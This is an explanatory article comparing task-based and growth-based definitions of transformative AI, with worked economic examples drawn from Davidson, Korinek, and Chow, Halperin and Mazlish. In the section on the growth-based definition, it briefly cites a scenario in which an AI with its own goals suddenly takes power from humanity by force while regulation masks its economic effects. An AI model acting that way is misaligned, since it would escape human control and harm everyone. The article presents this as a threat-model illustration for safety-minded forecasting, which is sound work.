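# Defining transformative AI by the tasks it can perform, and why the definition implies faster GDP growth

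## What does it mean to define transformative AI by tasks?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced this sense of the phrase in 2016. The definition is loose enough that two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a given system would count. Researchers who forecast the technology or model its effects have therefore looked for measurable criteria. Some use a level of ability, such as matching a skilled adult on a set of tests, and others use a rate of economic growth. A task-based definition uses the share of human work that AI can do. A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice, that contributes to output and that either a person or a machine can do. Cognitive tasks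 are roughly those a person could do remotely.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set a growth-based definition and a task-based one side by side. The three wanted to know how financial markets would behave if investors expected transformative AI, and for that they needed a sharp description of what investors would be expecting. They divided the future into two cases. They count as aligned transformative AI any technology that causes "growth in global GDP in excess of 30% per year". Unaligned AI is "technology that causes the extinction of humanity". (The labels come from the problem of making AI pursue goals that match human values.)

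The 30% threshold comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (world GDP), about ten times the recent pace. In the January 2023 forum post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used "transformative AI" for a cluster of related concepts and gave 30% growth as an example. By November they had made the example a definition, though they warn that the number is a rough approximation, not a precise prediction.

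A footnote to that definition gives the task-based alternative. Aligned transformative AI could instead mean technology that can perform 100% of the cognitive tasks that humans perform. They credit the idea of describing an economy by its tasks to a 1998 growth model by the economist Joseph Zeira, and the 100% threshold to a 2023 report by Davidson. They write that such technology would plausibly cause GDP growth to accelerate rapidly, so "for the purposes of this paper the distinction in definitions is not important".

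In principle, someone could check whether AI meets the task-based definition by watching machines work, while checking the growth-based definition requires only national accounts. The two definitions pick out the same technology only if having machines do all the cognitive work would make the economy grow much faster. Chow and colleagues don't explain how this would happen, but cite Davidson's 2023 estimates.

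The remark claims only that AI able to perform the tasks would accelerate growth. The footnote doesn't rule out that a technology could push growth past 30% while people still did some of the thinking. "Rapidly accelerate" is also weaker than "exceed 30%". *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an AI that can automate most human labour, and in its baseline version growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. That would be an enormous change, but it would not count as aligned transformative AI under the growth-based definition. The difference between 11% and 30% matters little for a paper about interest rates, because in the theory faster expected growth pushes rates the same way whether or not it reaches 30%, but it is central to understanding what the technology would do to the economy.

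(The footnote belongs to the version of November 2023. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list a version of June 2026 with "Real Interest Rates" in the title in place of "asset pricing". Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, describe that version as still built on the same pair of possibilities, rapid growth or an existential threat from AI.)

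Some economists who expect AI to become very capable dispute what that implies for economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so the disagreement is mostly about economics and timing.

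### GDP and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that the flour a baker buys is counted only once, as part of the price of the bread. Economists adjust GDP for inflation so that growth reflects more or better goods and services, not higher prices. World GDP is the sum of every country's GDP.

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to the whole total, including what earlier years added. A growth rate is easiest to grasp as a doubling time, which is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal.

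| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 20 years (start = 1) | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 | Chow and colleagues, as the ordinary pace |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.7 | Moll and Imas, top of their baseline |
| 11% | 6.6 years | 8.1 | Maresca, growth after automation |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 | Davidson, threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | about 1 million | Sholto Douglas, for the 2030s |

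Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advised people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. Even at the rate in the 30% row, output would grow about sevenfold in seven and a half years, an increase that takes a century at 2%.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether growth rates can change that much. Davidson notes that GDP per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which makes a sudden leap look unlikely. But over the last 10,000 years, the growth of gross world product has sped up a great deal. The right trend to extrapolate depends on what caused that acceleration and whether AI could restart it.

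### Labour, capital and productivity

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, L is labour in hours worked, and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, chips and other inputs that people have produced. The exponent α measures how much output responds to capital and is typically about one third. A is total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from a given bundle of inputs. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that measured capital and labour don't explain. They usually interpret its growth as technical progress.

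Suppose α is one third. Doubling both capital and labour then doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The next 26% requires doubling capital again, which takes twice as many new machines as the first doubling. A workshop with ten workers gets some use out of a second set of lathes but very little out of a fifth. Investment alone therefore cannot keep an economy accelerating while the number of workers stays fixed.

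Korinek (2024) applies this to economic history in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Before the industrial revolution, land was the scarce input and limited how many people could live off it. Afterwards, technology advanced and capital accumulated, since a society can invest part of its output in more machines. It cannot quickly produce more workers that way, so labour became the bottleneck, and its scarcity raised wages. Korinek defines transformative AI by tasks, as systems advancing toward mastery of all the cognitive work humans can do, including tasks that do not exist yet. If AI systems and robots can replace workers, a society can produce labour as it produces machines. In the formula above, K and L would then rise together, and doubling investment goods would double output instead of raising it by 26%.

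That is the simplest form of the intuition behind the footnote, but Korinek's argument rests on two assumptions that are not in the footnote. It covers physical labour, including robots, as well as cognitive labour, whereas the task-based definition covers only cognitive tasks. He also expects growth to accelerate both because capital builds up and because artificial brainpower would drive innovation, which in the formula means a faster rise in A.

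Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) report in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* that US investment in AI has surged since late 2022, but growth in total factor productivity, A, has remained close to its historical average. They regard this as consistent with the early phase of a "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology first divert resources from making goods to training workers and reorganising production, so measured productivity in the model falls before it rises. If this is happening now, low productivity growth today is weak evidence against high growth later. It is still some evidence against the idea that growth rises as soon as AI's abilities improve.

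### How tasks combine into output

The production function above treats labour as a single input. Task models instead treat output as the result of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. The value of automating a task then depends on how well more of that task can substitute for the others.

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. If a company answers customers by telephone and e-mail, and e-mail becomes much cheaper, it can move most of its answers to e-mail and still serve its customers. The two tasks substitute well, so σ is above 1. Cooking and washing up in a restaurant are poor substitutes, with σ below 1. A machine that cooked for free would help, but extra food would not make up for a lack of clean plates.

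A small calculation shows how much hangs on the number. Let output depend on two equally important tasks, in quantities x₁ and x₂, through the standard formula

Y = [½ x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ x₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Both quantities start at 1, so output starts at 1. Then a machine takes over the first task and does far more of it, while people go on doing the same amount of the second. (At σ = 1 exactly the formula breaks down, and its limit is the square root of x₁ times x₂, which has the same shape as the production function for capital and labour.)

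| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times as much of task 1 | With 100 times as much | With unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, output will never more than double, no matter how much the owner improves the machine. The second task is a bottleneck because nobody has automated it and nothing easily substitutes for it, so it limits total output. This is why the 100% in the task-based definition matters. An AI that performs only one of the two tasks, however well, is halfway to the definition by task count, but its effect on output may be far smaller than that of an AI that performs both.

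### A higher level or faster growth

The bottom row of that table also illustrates a distinction central to much of the dispute. A technology can raise the level of output, after which growth returns to its old pace, or it can raise the growth rate itself. People describe both as "AI boosting growth".

A hypothetical economy has an output of 100 and grows at 2% a year. In one scenario, a new technology raises output by 20% almost at once, and growth then continues at 2%. In another, output doesn't jump, but growth rises permanently to 3%.

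| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 122 | 149 | 269 |
| One-off rise of 20% in the level | 120 | 146 | 178 | 323 |
| Growth of 3% instead of 2% | 100 | 134 | 181 | 438 |

The economy with the one-off rise stays ahead for nearly nineteen years. After that, the faster-growing economy pulls further ahead each year, because its lead over the original path compounds while the other economy's lead stays at 20%.

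A one-time gain in output and a lasting rise in its growth rate are hard to tell apart in real data, because no technology spreads overnight. Suppose AI doubles output over twenty years and then adds nothing further. With ordinary growth of 2%, the economy would grow about 5.6% a year for two decades, and the slowdown would be visible only afterwards. The baseline of Moll and Imas can also be read as a one-time gain. Fifteen years of growth at 4.5% instead of 2% would leave the economy about 44% larger than it would otherwise have been, but this alone doesn't show whether the higher rate would last.

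The definitions also leave open whether faster growth has to last. Chow and colleagues require growth above 30% a year but set no minimum number of years. A one-off rise of 28% in the level of world output, combined with the usual 2% growth, would push growth above 30% for a single year. That would be enough to resolve a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, on when gross world product will grow by more than 30% in a single year. Andrews and Farboodi themselves define transformative AI as a technology with a large and sustained impact on living standards. A large enough permanent rise in the level of output would meet that definition too, even if growth then returned to 2%.

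For the growth rate to rise and stay higher, something must keep increasing after machines take over the tasks. In Korinek's account, this could be the stock of machines, which the economy can expand using its own growing output, or the flow of new ideas.

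## How does a task-based definition differ from definitions by ability, by impact and by growth?

Most definitions of transformative AI and the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) use one of four criteria: the technology's effect on society, its effect on economic growth, its performance compared with people's, or how much of people's work it could do. Researchers often use the same term with different criteria. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) intended "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI, so a system could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) set the bar for transformative AI "somewhat higher than for AGI" because they also require wide economic usefulness.

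### Definitions by impact

Under Karnofsky's short definition, the change AI sets off has to be "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
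- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- It can be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that drives the transition itself.

The criterion about jobs and wages is a task-based definition within an impact definition, and it predates Davidson's by seven years. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the shorter one, but he added that neither strictly implies the other, so the link between doing the tasks and changing the world was a forecast.

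Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One, from Allan Dafoe, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but it is hard to say how much change is radical. They instead proposed three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also shifts the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

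Only the top level matches Karnofsky's meaning, and it is far above the middle one. Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life, but The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Someone who expects AI to be "transformative" like electricity has therefore not predicted growth above that rate.

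Impact definitions cover things that economic statistics miss, such as a government's ability to watch everyone. However, historians may not be able to judge whether a system qualifies until decades later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this delay by counting a system's *potential* for impact, but applying their definition requires a theory of which abilities lead to which impacts. They suggest that the top level of their scheme would probably come from systems able to do the majority of economically relevant tasks, but they define that level by the change in society rather than by the tasks.

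### Definitions by growth

A growth-based definition, such as the 30% threshold that Chow and colleagues took from Davidson, uses a number instead of a historian's judgement. According to Open Philanthropy, its researcher Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use productivity instead of GDP. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their definition, transformative AI increases growth in total factor productivity by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. A rough calculation suggests that this is a lower threshold than the 30% line. In the production function for capital and labour, once capital has had time to keep pace with output, output per worker grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as productivity, A, or one and a half times as fast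 if α is one third. If A normally grows 1% a year, tripling its growth rate makes output per worker grow about 4.5% a year, and multiplying it by five gives about 7.5%.

So the lower end of the productivity definition falls within the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, and even the upper end is only a quarter of the way to 30%. Economists who think explosive growth is extremely unlikely could still expect transformative AI in this sense without contradicting themselves.

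Output growth could also get close to the 30% threshold with little growth in productivity (A). Growiec and Prettner expect that after full automation, growth would come mainly from building more computers and robots, and could approach 20–30% a year, their estimate of the historical pace of Moore's law. When output rises only because there are more machines, growth accounting attributes the increase to capital, and A stays the same.

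Both definitions also involve causation. National accounts record output growth, but someone still has to show that AI caused it. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that growth should stay steady or slow down unless advanced AI or one of a handful of other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, arrives. If growth jumps and there is no apparent rival explanation, the jump is attributed to AI. That seems fair for a jump to 30%, but it would be much harder to defend for a rise from 2% to 4%, because a good decade of ordinary investment and recovery could account for much of the increase.

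Defining transformative AI by its effect on growth makes sense for people who care about growth, such as investors. Davidson also values GDP as an indicator because it goes along with military power and technological progress. But the economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous abilities. GDP can also stop reflecting what AI can do. In Davidson's growth model, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion AGIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, because building a house takes physical inputs that more thinking can't replace.

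### Definitions by ability

Definitions by ability compare a system with people and leave out the economy. Karnofsky collected some older examples. Wikipedia at the time defined AGI by the ability to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". "High-level machine intelligence" meant a system that could do most people's jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

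Later definitions by ability come with a scale. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework ranks systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors used a well-educated adult as the standard and scored systems on tests in ten equally weighted areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

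Economists use ability definitions too, sometimes for a good reason. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a September 2025 conference whose participants had to assume that transformative AI already existed. The organisers described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They explain this as millions of systems, each at least as capable as the most brilliant people in nearly every kind of thinking, and 10 to 100 times as fast. The same three economists defined transformative AI by productivity growth in their research agenda. That definition would have been useless for the conference, because a participant who has to work out what AI does to growth can't start from a description that already includes the answer.

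Researchers can check whether an AI system meets an ability definition in the laboratory, before anyone deploys it. But performance in the laboratory can differ from usefulness in the economy. Test-setters choose questions they can mark, and a score doesn't include what the answers cost or whether anyone would pay for them. Greater intelligence is also not always what the economy lacks. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, a paper by Ben Jones for the same conference found that covering a broad range of tasks matters more for innovation than narrow superintelligence.

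### Definitions by tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures AI by the percentage of cognitive tasks it can "readily" perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A system at 100% can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and Davidson calls it AGI rather than transformative AI.

In a 2018 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, Katja Grace and co-authors asked 352 AI researchers to predict when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They called this high-level machine intelligence. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same name in an earlier survey for AI that can carry out most human professions. The dates from the two surveys therefore aren't directly comparable, although people often quote them side by side.

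Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans", which would, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. These definitions set noticeably different bars:

| | Which tasks | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, longer definition | Most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016 | Well enough to work unaided | About the same as employing people |
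| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | As well as a human professional | Adapting the work to AI must be profitable |
| Grace and co-authors | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| Growiec and Prettner | Every economically valuable task | Better than humans | No stated condition |

Of the three definitions that require full coverage, Davidson's is the easiest to meet. A system would only have to match professionals, and it could leave physical work, such as a plumber's lifting and soldering, to people.

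### What tasks add to ability

A task-based definition is a kind of ability definition, because performing 100% of cognitive tasks is itself a threshold of ability. A machine that can do any intellectual task a human can is very nearly the same thing as one that can do all cognitive tasks, and Davidson describes the percentage as a measure of capability. The task-based definition differs from exam-style definitions in its unit, the percentage of cognitive tasks a machine can perform, and this makes a difference in several places.

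One difference is the economic weighting of tasks. A test designer might give equal marks for bookkeeping and for solving chess puzzles. Davidson's measure weights each task in proportion to what people earn by doing it, so bookkeeping counts for a great deal and chess for almost nothing. The weights matter a lot for deciding whether AI has reached 20% or 50%. At 100% they only determine which tasks are included, because a system that can do all of them gets full marks however the marks are divided. Tasks that nobody earned money from in 2020 have a weight of zero, whether they are unpaid (comforting one's own child) or hadn't been invented yet.

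The definitions also differ in how they treat cost. Grace and co-authors require machines to be cheaper than workers. Davidson requires that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI, but deliberately leaves out the price of running it, expecting computing to be cheap enough by then. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case it would make more sense to track when automating the task becomes profitable.

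A definition that requires every task also differs from one based on an average score, because strength in one task can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose two systems each average 90% on ten tests. One scores 90% on every test. The other scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth, which tests whether it remembers what it learned last week. Their averages are the same, but the second system can't do any job that depends on remembering last week.

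For an economist, the most useful difference is that a share of tasks can go straight into a growth model, while an ability measure such as a percentile rank among skilled adults must first be translated into tasks. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build their model from a large number of tasks, weighted by their share of spending. They estimate GDP from a path for how many of those tasks AI affects, along with assumptions such as how widely firms use AI and how much they gain per task. In the "modest" scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In the "extreme" scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year.

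(They describe the effects in the extreme scenario as "transformative", though 15% is only half of what Chow and colleagues require.)

Davidson concedes that a task-based definition also has drawbacks, because the percentage will be hard to measure in practice and the economy doesn't have a fixed set of tasks. In a forum post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of those tasks. In a 2024 draft with Brynjolfsson and Agrawal, Korinek raises the same difficulty with milestones such as the one proposed by the investor Vinod Khosla, 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs.

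Fixing the task list at 2020 stops it from drifting, but the list becomes outdated as the economy changes. AI could perform every task on it while people earned their living from work that came later. The Gradient's essay rejects task lists for roughly this reason, since the tasks that turn out to matter might be ones nobody thought to include, and defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact instead. Korinek's wording extends to tasks that do not exist yet, which solves the problem in principle but makes the definition even harder to check.

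### When rapid growth is part of the definition

If transformative AI means technology that causes growth above 30% a year, then "transformative AI brings rapid growth" is true by definition, just as "heatwaves bring hot weather" is. No discovery about AI or the economy could be evidence against it. The definition leaves open whether any such technology will ever exist.

If transformative AI means AI that can do every cognitive task, "transformative AI will bring rapid growth" is a claim about how economies work, and it can be false. Suppose that by 2045 machines can do all the cognitive work people do, at a lower price, but construction, energy and regulation hold world GDP growth to 5% a year. Someone using the growth-based definition would say that transformative AI had not arrived, while someone who agreed on all these facts but used the task-based definition would say that it had arrived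 without bringing rapid growth.

The choice of definition affects how people read forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks by 2100, and a 50% chance that growth then passes 30%. A second forecaster gives 50% for the technology and 90% for the growth. If we ignore other routes to fast growth, both give transformative AI a 45% chance under the growth-based definition, even though they disagree about both the engineering and the economics. If AI became able to do all cognitive tasks tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's to 90%.

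Open Philanthropy reports that Cotra saw about an 80% chance, by 2100, of AI that drives economic growth of 20–30% a year. A reader who accepts that estimate must be at least 80% confident about the economics as well as the technology. Someone who agreed with Cotra about the technology but doubted the growth would have to reject it.

The growth-based definition is reasonable in a study of interest rates like that of Chow and colleagues, who assume the growth and work out what follows. Their result isn't true by definition, but the assumption can't serve as evidence that capable AI would make economies grow.

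An argument about transformative AI can go wrong by switching definitions halfway through. For example, someone might argue that AI will soon be able to do every cognitive task, so transformative AI is near, and that transformative AI brings growth of 30% a year, so such growth is near. Each step can sound fine, but the first uses the task-based definition and the second is certain only under the growth-based one. Growiec and Prettner come close to inviting this mistake when they follow their task-based definition directly with Karnofsky's line about the industrial revolution, as if the two were equivalent, though Karnofsky kept them apart.

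By contrast, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state the connection to growth as a finding. Across the models they review, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. This finding is informative because the result could have been different and because critics can examine the models' assumptions.

(The separation isn't perfect. If a task-based definition requires the AI to be profitable to use, it already has a little economics in it, and a machine that is no use to any business fails by definition. But there is a very long way from "some firm would gain by using this" to 30% a year.)

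### Four hypothetical systems

The four kinds of definition are easiest to tell apart when they classify the same machine differently. In the table, "impact" means meeting Karnofsky's short definition, "growth" means reaching the 30% threshold, "ability" means matching skilled adults on a broad set of tests, and "tasks" means performing 100% of cognitive tasks at a profit.

| Hypothetical system | Impact | Growth | Ability | Tasks |
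|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every exam, but costs more to run than the people it would replace | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Does 95% of cognitive tasks by value, cheaply | Probably | Uncertain | Depends on whether the tests cover the missing 5% | No |
| Can do every cognitive task cheaply, but governments ban its use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does one kind of research superbly and doubles world growth from 3% to 6% | Possibly | No | No | No |

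The standard objection to defining transformative AI by ability is that the definition would include a system that can pass exams but costs more than people. This objection is mostly fair, but whether such a system is too expensive depends on the task. At $2,000 an hour, it would be far too expensive for bookkeeping but might be a bargain for designing a drug, so it would probably, but not certainly, fail to meet a definition by impact.

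With the 95% system, the task-based definition is the one that looks unreasonable. The system could do far more than half the world's cognitive work by value, and if that work earns most of the world's wages, the system easily meets Karnofsky's longer definition. Refusing to call it transformative because of the last 5% seems pedantic, unless that 5% holds back all the rest, as an economist who insists on 100% is betting it would.

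The banned system shows the difference between what AI can do and what people do with it. Davidson's measure counts AI that *could* readily automate the tasks, whether or not anyone lets it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would probably count it too, since they go by potential, so impact-based definitions disagree about this case. A total ban is extreme, but the forum post describes a more ordinary gap between capability and use. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. Deploying it, from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, would take about ten years, assuming the AI shared human goals. During those years, growth figures would understate what AI could do.

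For anyone worried about safety, the most serious fault of the growth-based definition is that a government watching GDP could get no warning of a dangerous AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a scenario in which regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until an AI with its own goals suddenly takes power from humanity by force.

The narrow research system fails the 30% test by a wide margin. It would probably fail the productivity test as well, since doubling falls short of 3 to 5 times. It would still be one of the most important inventions in history. It fits the looser sense used by Trammell and Korinek, who call AI transformative if it breaks the long stability of growth in output per person, or of the share of income that goes to labour. (By that standard AI could be transformative without any extra growth, if wages simply stopped being a large part of income.)

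Karnofsky had narrow systems like this in mind when choosing a term looser than AGI. One example was AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose the narrow system raised growth from 3% to slightly over 30%, instead of doubling it. It would then meet the growth-based definition, though it would still be nowhere near performing 100% of cognitive tasks. Someone who tracked only the share of tasks AI can do would see one small category of work automated and miss the fastest growth in history.

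## What counts as performing every cognitive task?

By Davidson's definition, AI reaches 100% when it can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Nearly every word of that is a condition, and several have a meaning that differs from ordinary speech. ("Practically" matters too. Davidson writes "~100%", so a few odd exceptions wouldn't disqualify a system.)

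### Which tasks are cognitive

A cognitive task is "any part of the workflow that could in principle be done remotely" or that the human brain does. The first criterion covers nearly all office jobs, and the second adds the mental work in jobs that nobody could do from home. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives the example of a plumber, who looks at the leak, listens to the pipes, chooses a plan and decides from second to second what to do next. All of that is cognitive, but moving the hands isn't. An AI could do the plumber's cognitive work by watching through a camera and telling an untrained person which way to turn the wrench.

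The definition therefore covers much more than desk jobs. It also makes the value of cognitive work harder to separate from that of physical work, because a plumber does both at once and the customer pays a single price.

Davidson uses "task" to mean a lowest-level subtask, so that AI either can do it or can't. Proofreading a document or giving medical advice involves many subtasks, and those may have subtasks of their own. A program that catches spelling mistakes but misses contradictions can do one proofreading task but not another.

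### How well, and how easily

An AI counts as performing a cognitive task if it does the task as well as someone who does it for a living. An AI that translates contracts as well as a working legal translator meets this standard, even if a few dozen people in the world translate them better.

An AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could finish the changes within a year if they made it a priority. Suppose an AI could schedule a hospital's operations, but only after the staff had spent four years putting every department's records into one format. That AI can't readily do the scheduling. If the hospital could make the change in eight months but puts it off for ten years, the AI still counts as readily able to do the scheduling.

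The AI can be one system or a group of systems. Early writing about AGI tended to assume one machine with general abilities, while some later authors suggested many narrow AIs that are general only as a group. Davidson tried not to take a strong position in the *Takeoff speeds report*, but his simulation fits the second picture better because it contains dozens of tasks that each need different amounts of computing power. One program might read X-rays, another might write to the patients, and a third might decide which program to use. That decision is also cognitive work, so specialist programs with nothing to coordinate them would not perform 100% of cognitive tasks. Davidson expects a unified system better than people at nearly everything to follow very soon after the group.

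### How much each task counts

Written as a formula, Davidson's weighting by earnings is

weight of a task = money people earn while doing it ÷ money people earn in total

Each person's contribution is the time they spend on the task multiplied by their hourly wage. Imagine an economy with two workers who each work 40 hours a week, a lawyer on $100 an hour and a clerk on $20.

| Task | Lawyer's hours | Clerk's hours | Share of all hours | Share of all earnings |
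|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 30 | 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Answering e-mail | 10 | 20 | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| Filing | 0 | 20 | 25% | 8.3% |

An AI that can handle the e-mail and filing could do 62.5% of the work by time, but only 37.5% by value.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives a more exact version based on GDP. If doing 1% more of a task would raise GDP by x%, the task's weight is x. The two versions give the same relative weights when the economy allocates its resources efficiently, because employers then pay for an extra hour of work what that hour adds to output. They differ where pay doesn't match what the work contributes, as may be the case for a badly paid carer.

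Davidson fixes the weights at their 2020 values because automation changes them. Machines made food cheap and abundant, so producing it now accounts for a much smaller part of the economy, while healthcare and education, which are harder to automate, account for more. With weights that changed every year, AI could take over task after task and its percentage might hardly rise, since each task would lose weight once machines did it. (*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the year as 2022 in one place and 2020 in another, but nothing in the argument depends on it.)

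### Performing a task and automating it

AI can perform a task if one copy can do it. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing it now. In an example from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion e-mails a day, AI can automate e-mail writing only when it can produce more than a billion equally useful ones a day. The amount of work to replace can also grow as AI automates other tasks. If people who no longer write e-mails spend the time programming, AI has to do more programming before it can replace them there.

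A standard estimate of the human brain's processing power is 10^15 calculations a second, and the A100, the AI chip Davidson used for his estimate, does about 10^14. By these rough numbers, ten A100s would match one brain, and ten billion would match a billion people working at the same time. If the world had only ten chips, AI might be able to perform every cognitive task, but GDP would hardly change.

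The footnote by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish requires only that the technology "can perform" the tasks. One machine in a laboratory would satisfy the literal wording, but the growth they expect would need a great many copies.

Davidson thinks a lack of computing power will rarely hold back automation, because a world with enough chips to train such an AI would have enough to run a huge number of copies. This argument is weaker if training needs much less computing power than he assumed, because AI could then arrive before there were enough chips to run it everywhere. The people who expect AI soonest therefore have the most reason to distinguish between AI that can perform every cognitive task and AI that is already performing them all.

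### What a fifth of the tasks is worth

Davidson's main forecast starts when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He admits the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

He estimates that automating that 20% of the work would be worth $10 trillion a year. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to people for their labour, so the estimate is 20% of $50 trillion. By the same arithmetic, automating 1% of tasks would be worth $0.5 trillion a year, and 6% would be worth $3 trillion.

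In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the $10 trillion figure "a bit aggressive" because many tasks include some physical labour. But AI would probably do more of each task than the people it replaced, because it would be cheaper.

The figure also depends on what those people do next. If a translator loses work to AI and finds equally valuable work, the economy has both the translations and the new work, and output rises by roughly the translator's old wage. If the translator stays unemployed, the economy has only the translations it had before. Davidson's simulation assumes that people move to other tasks immediately.

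On these numbers, automating 20% of tasks would raise the level of world GDP by 10%. By the same calculation, automating all tasks would add $50 trillion and raise GDP by half, which is less than two years of growth at 30%. Saving the world's wage bill is therefore not enough to produce explosive growth. Machines would also have to do far more work than people ever did, or find ways to make all work more productive.

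### Why Davidson doesn't measure progress by growth

Davidson considered using growth rates instead, such as how long world GDP growth takes to go from 5% to 30% a year. Because bottlenecks can make GDP lag far behind AI's abilities, he uses the share of tasks as his main measure and reports growth alongside it.

A growth forecast also needs more assumptions, because the forecaster has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how much regulation, equipment shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing firms will hold it back. These obstacles may affect some fields more than others. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that regulation might keep AI out of ordinary goods and services without slowing its use in software research. A shortage of physical equipment might slow technological progress but still leave whoever controls the AI with a huge military advantage.

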